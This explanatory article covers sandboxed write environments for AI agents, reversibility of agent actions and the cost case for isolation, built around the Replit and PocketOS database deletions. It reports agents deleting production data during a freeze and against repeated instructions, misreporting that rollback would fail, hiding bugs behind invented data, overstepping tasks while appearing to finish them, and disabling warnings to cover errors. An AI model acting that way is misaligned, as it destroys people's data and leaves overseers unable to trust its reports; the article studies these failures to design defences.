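# Sandboxed write environments for AI agents: isolation, realistic test data and reversible mistakes

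## What a sandboxed write environment is, and the database deletion that made the case for one

A sandboxed write environment is a separate system, usually a copy or imitation of a live one, in which an AI agent can create, change and delete data without changing the live system. An agent here means an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or calling online services, and each such action is a tool call. Many tool calls only read data, such as those that list files or look up a customer. Sandboxes exist because other tool calls write data, and a single mistaken deletion can destroy data people need. An agent may make that mistake in the middle of a long run with nobody watching. Programmers have worked on private copies of their systems for decades, for much the same reason.

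### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, tried out Replit, a service on which people build applications by describing what they want to an agent. He liked it at first. On 17 July he called it addictive, with $607.70 in extra charges after three and a half days on one project, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the AI Incident Database's stored copy of a report in The Register. In later posts, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports.

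The agent ran commands that wiped the project's production database. A database is an organised store of records that programs read and alter by sending it commands, and production is the live system and data that real users depend on. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meaning that nothing in production was to change. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025), when he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked on seeing empty query results. The panic deserves little weight as an explanation, since a language model asked for a reason will generate a plausible one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

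The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work in this case. On 19 July Lemkin posted that it had worked. Lemkin and Nolan both report that the data was recovered, but their accounts differ slightly on how, because Nolan describes the recovery as manual.

According to Nolan, the data missing until the database was restored covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr's own account lists 1,206 executive records and "1,196+" company profiles. These exact figures probably came from the agent, which had just been wrong about the rollback, because Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows the same numbers, including the plus sign, in the agent's own admission. Nobody seems to have published an independent count, but the order of magnitude is likely right, since SaaStr repeated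 it after getting the data back. Lemkin also complained about a database of 4,000 fictional people, which was a separate error and not part of the loss.

The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that he had not published the full sequence of prompts, that "production" was a grand word for a quickly made pet project, and that Replit's beginner documentation plainly described a rollback covering database changes. These points are fair, but the second matters less than it seems to, because a larger business with the same set-up would have been exposed in the same way.

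The underlying fault was the set-up. An environment is a running arrangement of software together with the data and settings it uses, and builders normally keep a development environment, where they try things, separate from production. SaaStr explains that on Replit at the time, one database served both, which Lemkin's company had not realised. An agent doing ordinary development work therefore held a working credential (a password, key or similar secret that a system accepts as permission to act) for live data. The rollback that The Stack found in the documentation applied to the development environment, so the shared database that exposed the live records to the agent probably also allowed the rollback to restore them.

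Masad replied on 20 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and called the deletion unacceptable. The main fix was to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Replit first released this as a beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also promised better restore functions, a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code, and access to Replit's internal documentation, which the agent had lacked when it gave the wrong answer about rollback.

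Of these, only the separation would have stopped the deletion. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. An instruction is text that the model processes, and the model may not follow it when it makes its next tool call. Taking away the credential works even if the model ignores its instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, every app has a development database and a production database, and programs find their database through a setting that has the same name in both environments but a different value in each. The agent works with the development value. It cannot modify production data and can view it only through a read-only copy, but changes it makes to the structure of the development database pass to production when the user publishes.

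### Three conditions

A sandboxed write environment, or sandbox, is a place where an agent can write, the writes stay inside, and the owner can discard everything.

The sandbox's value comes from letting the agent write. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Data Environments* that most of today's data agents only read. Their example is a tax agent that pulls transaction records and estimates last quarter's revenue. If the estimate is wrong, the user gets a wrong answer. Once the same agent also reconciles the accounts and files the return, an error changes accounting records and ends up in a legally binding document submitted to the authorities. Testing how the agent behaves in that second job requires an environment where it can write.

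Keeping an agent's writes inside the sandbox is usually called isolation, and it has to hold for every action available to the agent, including ones nobody expects it to take. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the reason for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and the agent's entire job is to explore, unanticipated actions included. The paper therefore sets a rule without exceptions that a web agent capable of real side effects must train against a sandboxed copy, a mock back-end or a dry run, and never against the live site. A dry run, in which a command only reports what it would do, is safe but fails the writing condition, because the agent never gets to work with the results of its own changes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual ways isolation breaks: an unrestricted command line, a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox,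 and an unfiltered communication channel.

To meet the last condition, disposal, people only need to be able to delete the sandbox and make another. They don't have to work out what the agent did or reverse it step by step. This is only painless if the sandbox is isolated from real users, because deleting it also deletes anything of value they have put there. Replit's rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's edits, and on a busy live system it would also have discarded whatever customers had entered since.

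Researchers also use the word "sandbox" in another sense. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. Its purpose is to provide grounds for believing a claim about the system under test, such as that a robot's grip is safe. This definition only partly overlaps with that of a sandboxed write environment, because it includes supervised trials in the real world, where the writes are real, but excludes a sandbox that protects production without keeping logs.

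### What a sandbox is not

A read-only connection protects live data by blocking every write. This is enough for an agent that answers questions about sales figures, and it is simpler than a sandbox. It doesn't work for an agent that must restructure a table or clean up duplicate customer records. Replit now combines read-only access with a sandbox by letting its agent read the production database and write to the development database.

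An approval prompt pauses the agent before a tool call so that a person can decide whether to allow it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses such prompts under isolation, alongside coding agents that run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files. Both limit the damage an agent can do, but in different ways. A prompt lets a person decide on a write without changing where it lands, so if they approve a bad deletion, the live records are gone. The person also has to judge the command before seeing its effect, which is hard for anyone who could not have written it themselves, and Replit aims its product at those people.

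Approval is still useful. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) arranges permissions for coding agents in tiers. Browsing and log analysis need only read access. Editing code, running tests and temporarily installing packages happen inside an isolated workspace. Network access, credentials, deployment and destructive file operations require a person's consent because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox, so people approve only these few actions and let the rest run.

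A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which a firm tries out a product while a public authority supervises. It shares little with a sandboxed write environment except the name. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, traces the concept to British financial technology regulation in 2016. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to set up or join at least one for AI. A later amendment, summarised in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, moved the deadline for national authorities from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The supervised trial runs for a limited time under an agreed plan, but the Act allows testing "in real-world conditions", so the system can affect real people and real records. The arrangement does not require a technical barrier between the AI system and live data, so a firm in a regulatory sandbox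 could lose a database just as Lemkin did.

### Two hard cases

Containers are widely used to give a program its own files and keep it from touching the rest of the machine. An agent in a container can delete every file it sees without lasting harm. But if the container's settings include the password to the production database, perhaps because the application would not start without it, the agent can also connect over the network and delete every customer record. Destroying the container afterwards would not restore those records. This setup is not a sandbox, however well the container confines the code, even if the agent has been told not to use the password.

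Whether the container meets the isolation condition depends on what the agent can do. If the password permits only reading, the agent cannot damage production and the condition holds, though the agent can see private data, which is a separate problem. If the network blocks all traffic to the production database, the password is useless, and the container meets the condition as long as nobody loosens the network rule. But an agent may not need a password. Ang and colleagues describe one that copies a running Python program to try out alternative database designs. The program already has an open connection to the database, so if the agent copies the program but not the database, changes made in one experiment affect the others.

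Replit's commercial product had this fault. Under its older database system, forking an app (making a separate copy to work on) also copied the database address, so the original, the fork and their published versions all used one database. Experiments in a fork could therefore change the original app's data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026. The fork shows why isolating files alone is not enough, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends isolating files, network and credentials together and imitating outside services.

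The other case, a test account at the card payment company Stripe, is a better sandbox even though it runs on computers the agent's owner doesn't control. An agent building an online shop can create customers in the account and take payments with test card numbers, all of which it sends to Stripe over the open internet. Stripe's *Testing use cases* specifies that live mode can't access objects in a test account, that test accounts can't access live objects, and that card networks don't process the test payments. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, a coding agent can also create an anonymous test account with working keys by running one command, without registering, so its owner can abandon a spoiled account and start on a fresh one. The test account meets all three conditions, so a sandbox doesn't have to run on the owner's machine or copy anything the owner has.

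Stripe's boundary depends on which credentials the agent holds. According to Stripe, its older test mode is open to everyone with access to the production account, whereas its newer sandboxes are separate accounts with their own lists of users. An agent with a login to the production account can reach both test and live data, so it is no better isolated than the container with the password. The boundary also covers only what happens at Stripe. If the shop's own software emails a receipt to a real address after a successful test payment, that email is still sent.

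## Which agent actions can be undone

Lemkin got his records back because Replit kept checkpoints that covered the database. On a system with no saved copy, the same command would have destroyed the records permanently. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the deployment, meaning the system the agent works on and its backups, permissions and users.

Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In a real deployment, somebody must also have the information and permissions to carry out that sequence. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. The configuration then contains only the new value, so nobody knows to restore 30 unless someone recorded it first. If the setting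 did not exist before, undoing the change means deleting it, so the record must also show whether the setting existed.

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied irreversible actions before language models could use tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions two early approaches. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (*Leave no Trace*, 2017) trained agents to reset themselves, so that they could avoid states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, revised in 2019) penalised agents for reducing the set of states they could still reach. Both approaches train agents to be cautious, while much of the recent work on tool-using agents classifies their actions instead.

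### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a user who changes their mind while an agent is halfway through a task. Software can always cut the agent's own working text back to an earlier point. The agent's effects on the outside world are harder to take back, and the paper sorts actions by those effects:

- **No change to the world:** reading a file or querying a database. There is nothing to undo.
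- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists, and running it after the action leaves the world as it was. Deleting a newly created file is an example.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves things acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email.
- **Irreversible:** no further action makes up for it, or the cost is prohibitive. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

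Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the deployment. Deleting data without a backup is irreversible, but the same deletion is reversible if someone takes a complete backup beforehand.

Zhai and colleagues call the harmless class "idempotent", which is misleading. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so deleting a record is as idempotent as reading one. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this ordinary sense and applies it to deletions and overwritten settings. An engineer who let an agent run every "idempotent" command unsupervised could lose a database.

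From the classes, Zhai and colleagues derive a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) / (all tools available for the task)

In one of their test tasks, the agent plans an event. It can search for venues and search for caterers, which changes nothing. It can draft a plan, a budget and a guest list, all of which are reversible. Sending a proposal, booking the venue, ordering the catering, sending invitations and sending a reminder are compensable. Paying a deposit and paying the final bill are irreversible. Counting each of these actions as one tool gives a ratio of (2 + 3) / 12, or about 0.42.

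The ratio counts tools and ignores how often the agent calls them. Zhai and colleagues still infer from it that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. That would be true if agents used all their tools equally often, but they don't. For the 15-step event task, the formula gives a minimum of 8.75 such actions, but only seven steps are compensable or irreversible, because the agent uses its search and drafting tools more than the others. An agent with one payment tool and one search tool has a ratio of 0.5 even if it searches a thousand times for every payment.

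The paper's main proposition covers actions that conflict with what the user now wants. If the action changed nothing, nothing needs to be undone. If it was reversible, the agent runs the inverse, usually with little effort. If it was compensable, the agent must compensate for it, and no planner can avoid this. If it was irreversible, no plan can satisfy the new request in full.

The proof only unpacks the definitions, so the proposition is unsurprising, but it has a useful implication for agents. After a bad action, a tool with a built-in way to undo it helps more than a smarter model. Planning still matters a great deal before the action. A good planner leaves the payment until last, and Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps.

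They also ran an experiment with simulated tools, using DeepSeek-V3 in 1,008 runs. When a task included compensable or irreversible actions, the user's revision arrived right after the first such action and contradicted it. One version of the agent kept its work up to the first conflict and redid the rest. It discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a version that restarted from scratch, and the results were about as good (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5).

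The more relevant comparison is with an agent that knew about the revision from the start. When every tool was harmless or reversible, the agent that redid only the conflicting part scored 0.19 points lower than the informed one. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, it scored 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points lower. Including actions that could not be exactly reversed lowered quality, but the loss did not grow steadily as the ratio fell, so the ratio is at best a rough warning.

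### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a system exactly. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full earlier state. The person or account on whose authority the agent acts must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Finally, the changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider.

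Builders can often meet the first requirement by designing the tool for it. Lyu and colleagues write each tool in three parts: one saves whatever a reversal will need, one performs the action, and one restores the earlier state. For a command that drops a database, the first part must save the database's structure and rows, because the command destroys them. Lyu and colleagues found no such design for sending external email or making a payment, so they mark those tools as unrecoverable and hold the calls until every agent that comes earlier in a fixed order has finished.

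Recording the full state is difficult. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's working folder to an earlier saved state, or snapshot. The rewind does not reverse network requests or calls to outside services, and it does not affect processes running outside the folder. It can also miss changes inside the folder. If the top level is a repository in Git, the version-control program most software teams use, the rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits (its recorded sets of changes) in the history. This affected 2 of the 82 test tasks, but a developer who checked only the files would think the rewind had worked completely.

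Waghmare and Sufi found similar leftovers. They had an agent tool create a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a small database program, and then dropped the table. An empty internal bookkeeping table stayed behind. In Git, they undid a commit made in the middle of a merge, using the method recommended in their own catalogue's entry for the tool. This restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Neither leftover is a disaster, but an undo command can run without an error and still leave the system in a different state from the one it started in.

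The second requirement, authority, is not met when an action takes away the access needed to reverse it. For example, if an agent removes its owner's administrator role, an audit log may record exactly what the role was, but the owner can no longer restore it and has to ask someone else.

A copy can help with every requirement except the third. If an agent publishes a confidential price list, deleting the page restores the website, but a competitor who has read the list still knows the prices.

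A sandbox that meets the three conditions in the previous section satisfies these requirements almost automatically, because the original data sits outside it, the owner has the authority to discard the copy, and no outsider uses the copy. This is the main reason to prefer a sandbox over writing a careful undo routine for every tool, although discarding the copy undoes only the effects that stay inside the sandbox.

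### Five levels and a registry of tools

Waghmare and Sufi turn their requirements into a scale with five levels, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Closest of the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | No change to the world |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Reversible |
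| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Between compensable and irreversible |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act autonomously | Irreversible |

R3 is a useful addition because it covers the many real accidents that end with a support ticket, which don't fit on a scale that jumps from a cancellation fee to permanent loss. Changes to access rights and credentials also belong in R3.

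The two scales classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked someone's salary.

The class can therefore depend on both the tool and what the agent puts into the call, so Waghmare and Sufi include rules that examine the call's contents.

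They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these tools, 333 are at R0, 31 at R1, 18 at R2, 39 at R3 and 115 at R4. More than half of the 203 tools above R0 are therefore at R4, the irreversible end of the scale. This share is high partly because they cautiously start each tool at the level of its broadest possible effect.

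The validation is weak because AI helped draft the registry and the only reviewer, Sufi, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools he rated. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was common, so agreement across the whole registry would be higher, at roughly 74% if each level is weighted by its size. The R1 result is worrying because the review confirmed only one of the 31 tools that the registry labels restorable, and R1 is the highest level at which the suggested rule lets an agent write without asking.

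Blocking calls based on such labels can also lower task performance. Kang and colleagues score each possible undo sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and block a write if the score is below 0.8. They tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and in the retail domain it fell for five of the six models. Reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the blocking may still have been worthwhile, but an agent limited to reversible actions on a live system will leave some of its work unfinished.

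### When a colleague has written since

Suppose an agent edits a shared document at noon, a colleague adds a paragraph at one, and someone notices the agent's mistake at two. Restoring the snapshot from just before noon removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's mistake after a colleague had edited the same file, using four small text files. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. A guarded restore, which ran only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, kept the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's new paragraph in all four files. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the decision to a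 person.

In their database test, a tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and dropping the table then returned the database exactly to its starting state. An automatic check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was lost. In Git, a colleague committed after the agent did, and stepping back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the branch and left the agent's. These were a handful of staged cases with one edit at a time, so they show how the procedures behave but not how often people lose work this way.

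Sah and colleagues ran a larger test, with 300 tasks in which an agent changed its own tools and settings and a second, legitimate change followed. The goal was to undo the first change and keep the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed in every task because it also erases later changes. Saving and restoring only the values that the first change affected succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes were in the same part of the system, such as one ordered list. Recovery programs written by a model did worse, succeeding in 243 and 131 tasks respectively.

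Restoring a snapshot can also destroy evidence. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), rollback in the storage systems ZFS and WAFL discards everything after the restored snapshot, including traces of what went wrong. The paper's design keeps the abandoned history, so people can inspect it and the agent can return to it if the rollback was a mistake.

When a sandbox has only one agent, restoring the whole sandbox to an earlier state is good enough, though it is the crudest method, because the rollback can't erase anyone else's later work. If two agents share the sandbox, undoing one agent's mistake this way could also erase what the other has written since.

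### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the share of agent actions that can't be undone. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API for its Claude models and used Claude to classify them. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. If every call carried the same independent risk, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, but the risk depends on the agent's work. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files for hours without contacting anyone, while an agent that answers customers may send something irreversible every few minutes. Sampling by call also gives more weight to deployments that make many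 calls, so 0.8% is a poor guide to any particular deployment.

The figure is also much lower than the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi place at R4. The two figures are compatible because agents can call a few harmless tools very often and the definitions differ.

Anthropic's estimate has errors in both directions. Claude could not distinguish production from tests, so some of the emails it classed as irreversible may have gone to nobody. It also judged each call from the surrounding text, with little view of the customer's wider system, so it could have missed some irreversible actions. For example, a database deletion in what appears to be a development session looks routine, but the text may not show whether a backup exists or whether the development database is also the live one.

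Lemkin's project had that second fault. A count based on how calls look will tend to miss deletions that are permanent only because of a bad set-up.

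## The argument that cheap reversal justifies free writing

The case for sandboxes is mostly about cost. Discarding a copy takes no repair work, so an agent's owner can afford mistakes there that would be ruinous on live data. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes take destructive actions, and instructions do not bring the rate to zero.
2. The harm of an error depends on what it costs to undo.
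3. In a sandbox, undoing an error costs little more than discarding a copy.
4. Trying things out has value.

Therefore agents should write freely in a sandbox and under restriction in production.

### How far the premises hold

Lemkin's all-caps instructions did not stop Replit's agent, and later cases look similar. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider. When the company asked why, the agent quoted a standing rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). But the agent had deleted a storage volume, not run a git command, so the rule's wording did not strictly cover the deletion. People who write such rules can't list every destructive command in advance.

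Training helps models avoid destroying data. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid data-destructive actions, and the model scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding them, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, according to its system card. Even so, a later model, GPT-5.6, deleted some users' files in the summer of 2026. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model sometimes tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when people ran the agent with full access and no sandbox.

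None of this gives a rate per action. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closer, reporting that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. That is the worst result in the test, though, and many such changes are probably a nuisance rather than a loss.

The second premise is about how hard mistakes are to undo, which differed between the two companies. Lemkin got his data back within days. At PocketOS the usable backup was three months old, and Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale that also takes reversibility into account, from 0 for a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace to 10 for irreversible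 harm to a whole company. But a mistake can do harm even when undoing it is free, since a shop whose database is down for an hour loses sales.

The third premise is strongest when the same command is routine in one place and disastrous in another. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a developer's claim that the model cleared the tables of a live database by running "destructive integration tests". Such tests often empty a database and refill it with known records, which would have been harmless on a disposable copy.

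The premise that sandboxed mistakes are easy to reverse does not hold for leaked secrets. Of the 207 incidents and exploits that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* catalogues, 44% involved writing or overwriting files and 39% involved deleting them, and having the agent work on a copy of the files helps with both. The other 17% were leaks of passwords, keys and the like. Discarding the sandbox does not make a leaked key secret again, so permission to write freely inside it should not include permission to send data out freely.

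### A cost model

A small model shows how much a sandbox is worth. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a destructive error, *L* the loss if the error hits live data, and *r* the loss if it is undone in the sandbox. Let *d* be the chance that someone promotes the error (applies it from the sandbox to production) without noticing it. The sandbox's overhead, in time and money, is *s* per action.

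On live data, destructive errors cost pL per action on average. In the sandbox, the owner pays *s* every time, plus *r* for each error caught and *L* for each error promoted:

expected cost in the sandbox = s + p(1 − d)r + pdL

The sandbox pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

s < p(1 − d)(L − r)

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, *r* is $1 and *d* is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured *p* for agents in general. The sandbox is then worth up to about $9 per action if an error on live data costs $100,000, but less than one cent if it costs $100. The table shows the highest overhead worth paying for other values of *d*.

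| Loss on live data (*L*) | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.89 cents | 0.50 cents | 0.10 cents |
| $10,000 | 90 cents | 50 cents | 10 cents |
| $100,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |

*L* should be an average over possible errors, and rare disasters can account for most of it. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other one costs $100,000, the average is $1,099, and the sandbox is worth about ten cents per action at *d* = 0.1. An owner who looked only at typical errors would value it at under a cent per action.

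Under the model, the conclusion about production also seems too broad. If a live system holds only data that its owner can restore for a few dollars, restricting the agent there may cost more than it saves. Restrictions make sense where *L* is large, or where it is unknown, as in Lemkin's case.

### Gradual gains and abrupt losses

Ang and colleagues start from an even simpler equation, in which the value of automation is its benefits minus its costs. They argue that benefits build up slowly over many successful tasks, whereas costs come suddenly and are hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a production database or causes a cloud outage.

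This makes an agent's track record misleading. Suppose each action saves the owner $2, with *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *L* at $100,000. The owner loses an average of $8 per action, but over 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of seeing $2,000 in savings and no disaster. With the sandbox from the earlier example, the owner gains an average of about $1 per action before overhead.

Ang and colleagues expect the asymmetry to make people too cautious. They cite prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more than equal gains, and argue that one conspicuous failure can deter users more than its likelihood warrants. They conclude that better average reliability won't persuade people while a catastrophe remains plausible. This may be true after a failure, but many users seem to lean toward too little caution before one. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code,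 its coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission checks.

They also want the environment to limit the consequences of failure, and a sandbox does so only for errors that someone catches. At *d* = 0.1, the $100,000 loss is ten times less likely, but its size is unchanged. In the expected-cost model, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $10, which is reasonable for a large company with many agents. A startup that could not survive the loss should pay more than the model implies, and it also needs some protection against errors that no one catches.

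### The value of trying things out

So far the model counts only avoided losses. The fourth premise adds a benefit related to what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, a planner is deciding whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, and the planner will later learn more about what the land is worth undeveloped. Waiting keeps both choices available until then, so even a planner who is indifferent to risk should require more than a positive expected return before developing.

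An agent's owner faces the same kind of choice when deciding, for example, whether to reorganise a database. Suppose the change is equally likely to save $300 or to cost $500. Applied directly to production, it loses $100 on average, so the owner should decline. In a sandbox, the agent can make the change and see whether it saves or loses money. If the owner applies it to production only when it works, the average gain is $150 before overhead. If 10% of bad changes pass the test, the gain falls to $125.

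In the land case, Arrow and Fisher's planner learns by waiting, but waiting may reveal nothing about a database change, because someone has to make the change to find out what it does. On a live system, the owner must therefore choose between learning what the change does and preserving the ability to return to the original state. This difference favours sandboxes, because a copy allows both.

Agents benefit from this more often than land planners do, because they rarely finish a long task without backtracking. Ang and colleagues cite studies in which agents that could explore from intermediate states succeeded substantially more often on long tasks. If exploring is worth *v* per action, the condition becomes s < p(1 − d)(L − r) + v. A sandbox can then be worthwhile even where errors do little harm, although *v* is close to zero for an agent that only repeats the same routine edit.

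### Objection: agents could repair their own mistakes

If agents reliably reversed their own errors, owners could let them work on live data instead of a copy. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The errors arose naturally as ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempted tasks in three existing test environments: τ²-bench, with telecom and banking customers played by a model; BFCL, with scripted sequences of requests; and AppWorld, with tasks across personal apps. The researchers found actions that had left something in the wrong state and saved 129 checkpoints, each with the system's state and the conversation immediately after one error.

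Twelve models then continued from these checkpoints under four conditions: no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a plan for dealing with it. Two models did not run on AppWorld, which left 5,760 continuations. To recover fully, the agent had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the original task. In τ²-bench it also had to tell the customer about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims.

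The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a plan. Across all models, the rates were about 2% and 5%. For most models, being told of the error, or even its exact location, made almost no difference. Some models made further changes to what they had damaged. In about a quarter of its τ²-bench runs with a plan, gpt-oss-20b left the error uncorrected and kept changing the affected account or phone line.

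Agents often corrected the error without finishing the task, or finished the task without correcting the error. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten τ²-bench errors but left the customer's goal unmet every time, so it completed no recoveries. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment.

These results probably understate what the best agents can do. The researchers proved that 15 of the errors could not be fixed with the available tools, and did not establish whether another 57 could be. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. It also ran at low reasoning effort and only on the 75 checkpoints outside AppWorld.

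Even 54% is far too low to replace a copy. If an agent on live data repaired 16% of its errors at no cost, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall only from $10 to $8.40 per action. Better models should improve on this, but some errors cannot be corrected from the state they leave behind. The researchers analysed 30 BFCL runs state by state. In the nine where they could pinpoint when correction became impossible, the erroneous action itself made it so. After such an action, only a copy made beforehand would help.

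Working in a copy doesn't make the agent more competent. In a separate test, Dokme and colleagues applied the correction themselves before the agent continued, and agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If this happens in a sandbox, the owner can restore the copy again.

### Objection: errors are only postponed until promotion

A sandbox is pointless if people promote everything it produces, because at *d* = 1 the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and any overhead is wasted. People can also promote errors along with good work. On Replit, for example, if an agent mistakenly drops a column from the development database, publishing could delete that column's live data unless someone notices first.

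Most of what an agent does in a sandbox never needs to leave it. An agent may take 500 actions to arrive at one change, and its failed attempts and accidental deletions of test data can disappear when the sandbox is deleted. The owner can then examine one result instead of 500 commands before any live data changes.

How much this reduces *d* depends on the check. A good check compares everything that changed with what the task required, which is easier in a sandbox because the original is still there. Passing the task's tests isn't enough, as the AppWorld runs with leftover errors show. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* likewise found that agents often overstepped their task while still appearing to complete it. The 0.1 in the examples assumes a careful review and would be optimistic for a hurried one.

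### Objection: cheap undo breeds carelessness

People who feel protected may take more risks, which offsets some of the protection. The size of this effect, known as risk compensation, is disputed even for cars. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to offset the lives it should have saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belts saved lives and saw no significant risk compensation.

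None of that research concerns AI agents, and nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether agents make more errors when told their actions can be undone. The nearest evidence comes from *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put models in simulated dilemmas where a harmful action would serve their goal. When the stakes fell from life-threatening or major losses to minor fines, the share of runs ending in that action rose from 70.3% to 88.2%. This is suggestive, but the scenarios deliberately pushed models towards misconduct, such as disabling warnings to cover up an error. A model that breaks a rule when little is at stake may not also be more likely to delete the wrong folder by accident.

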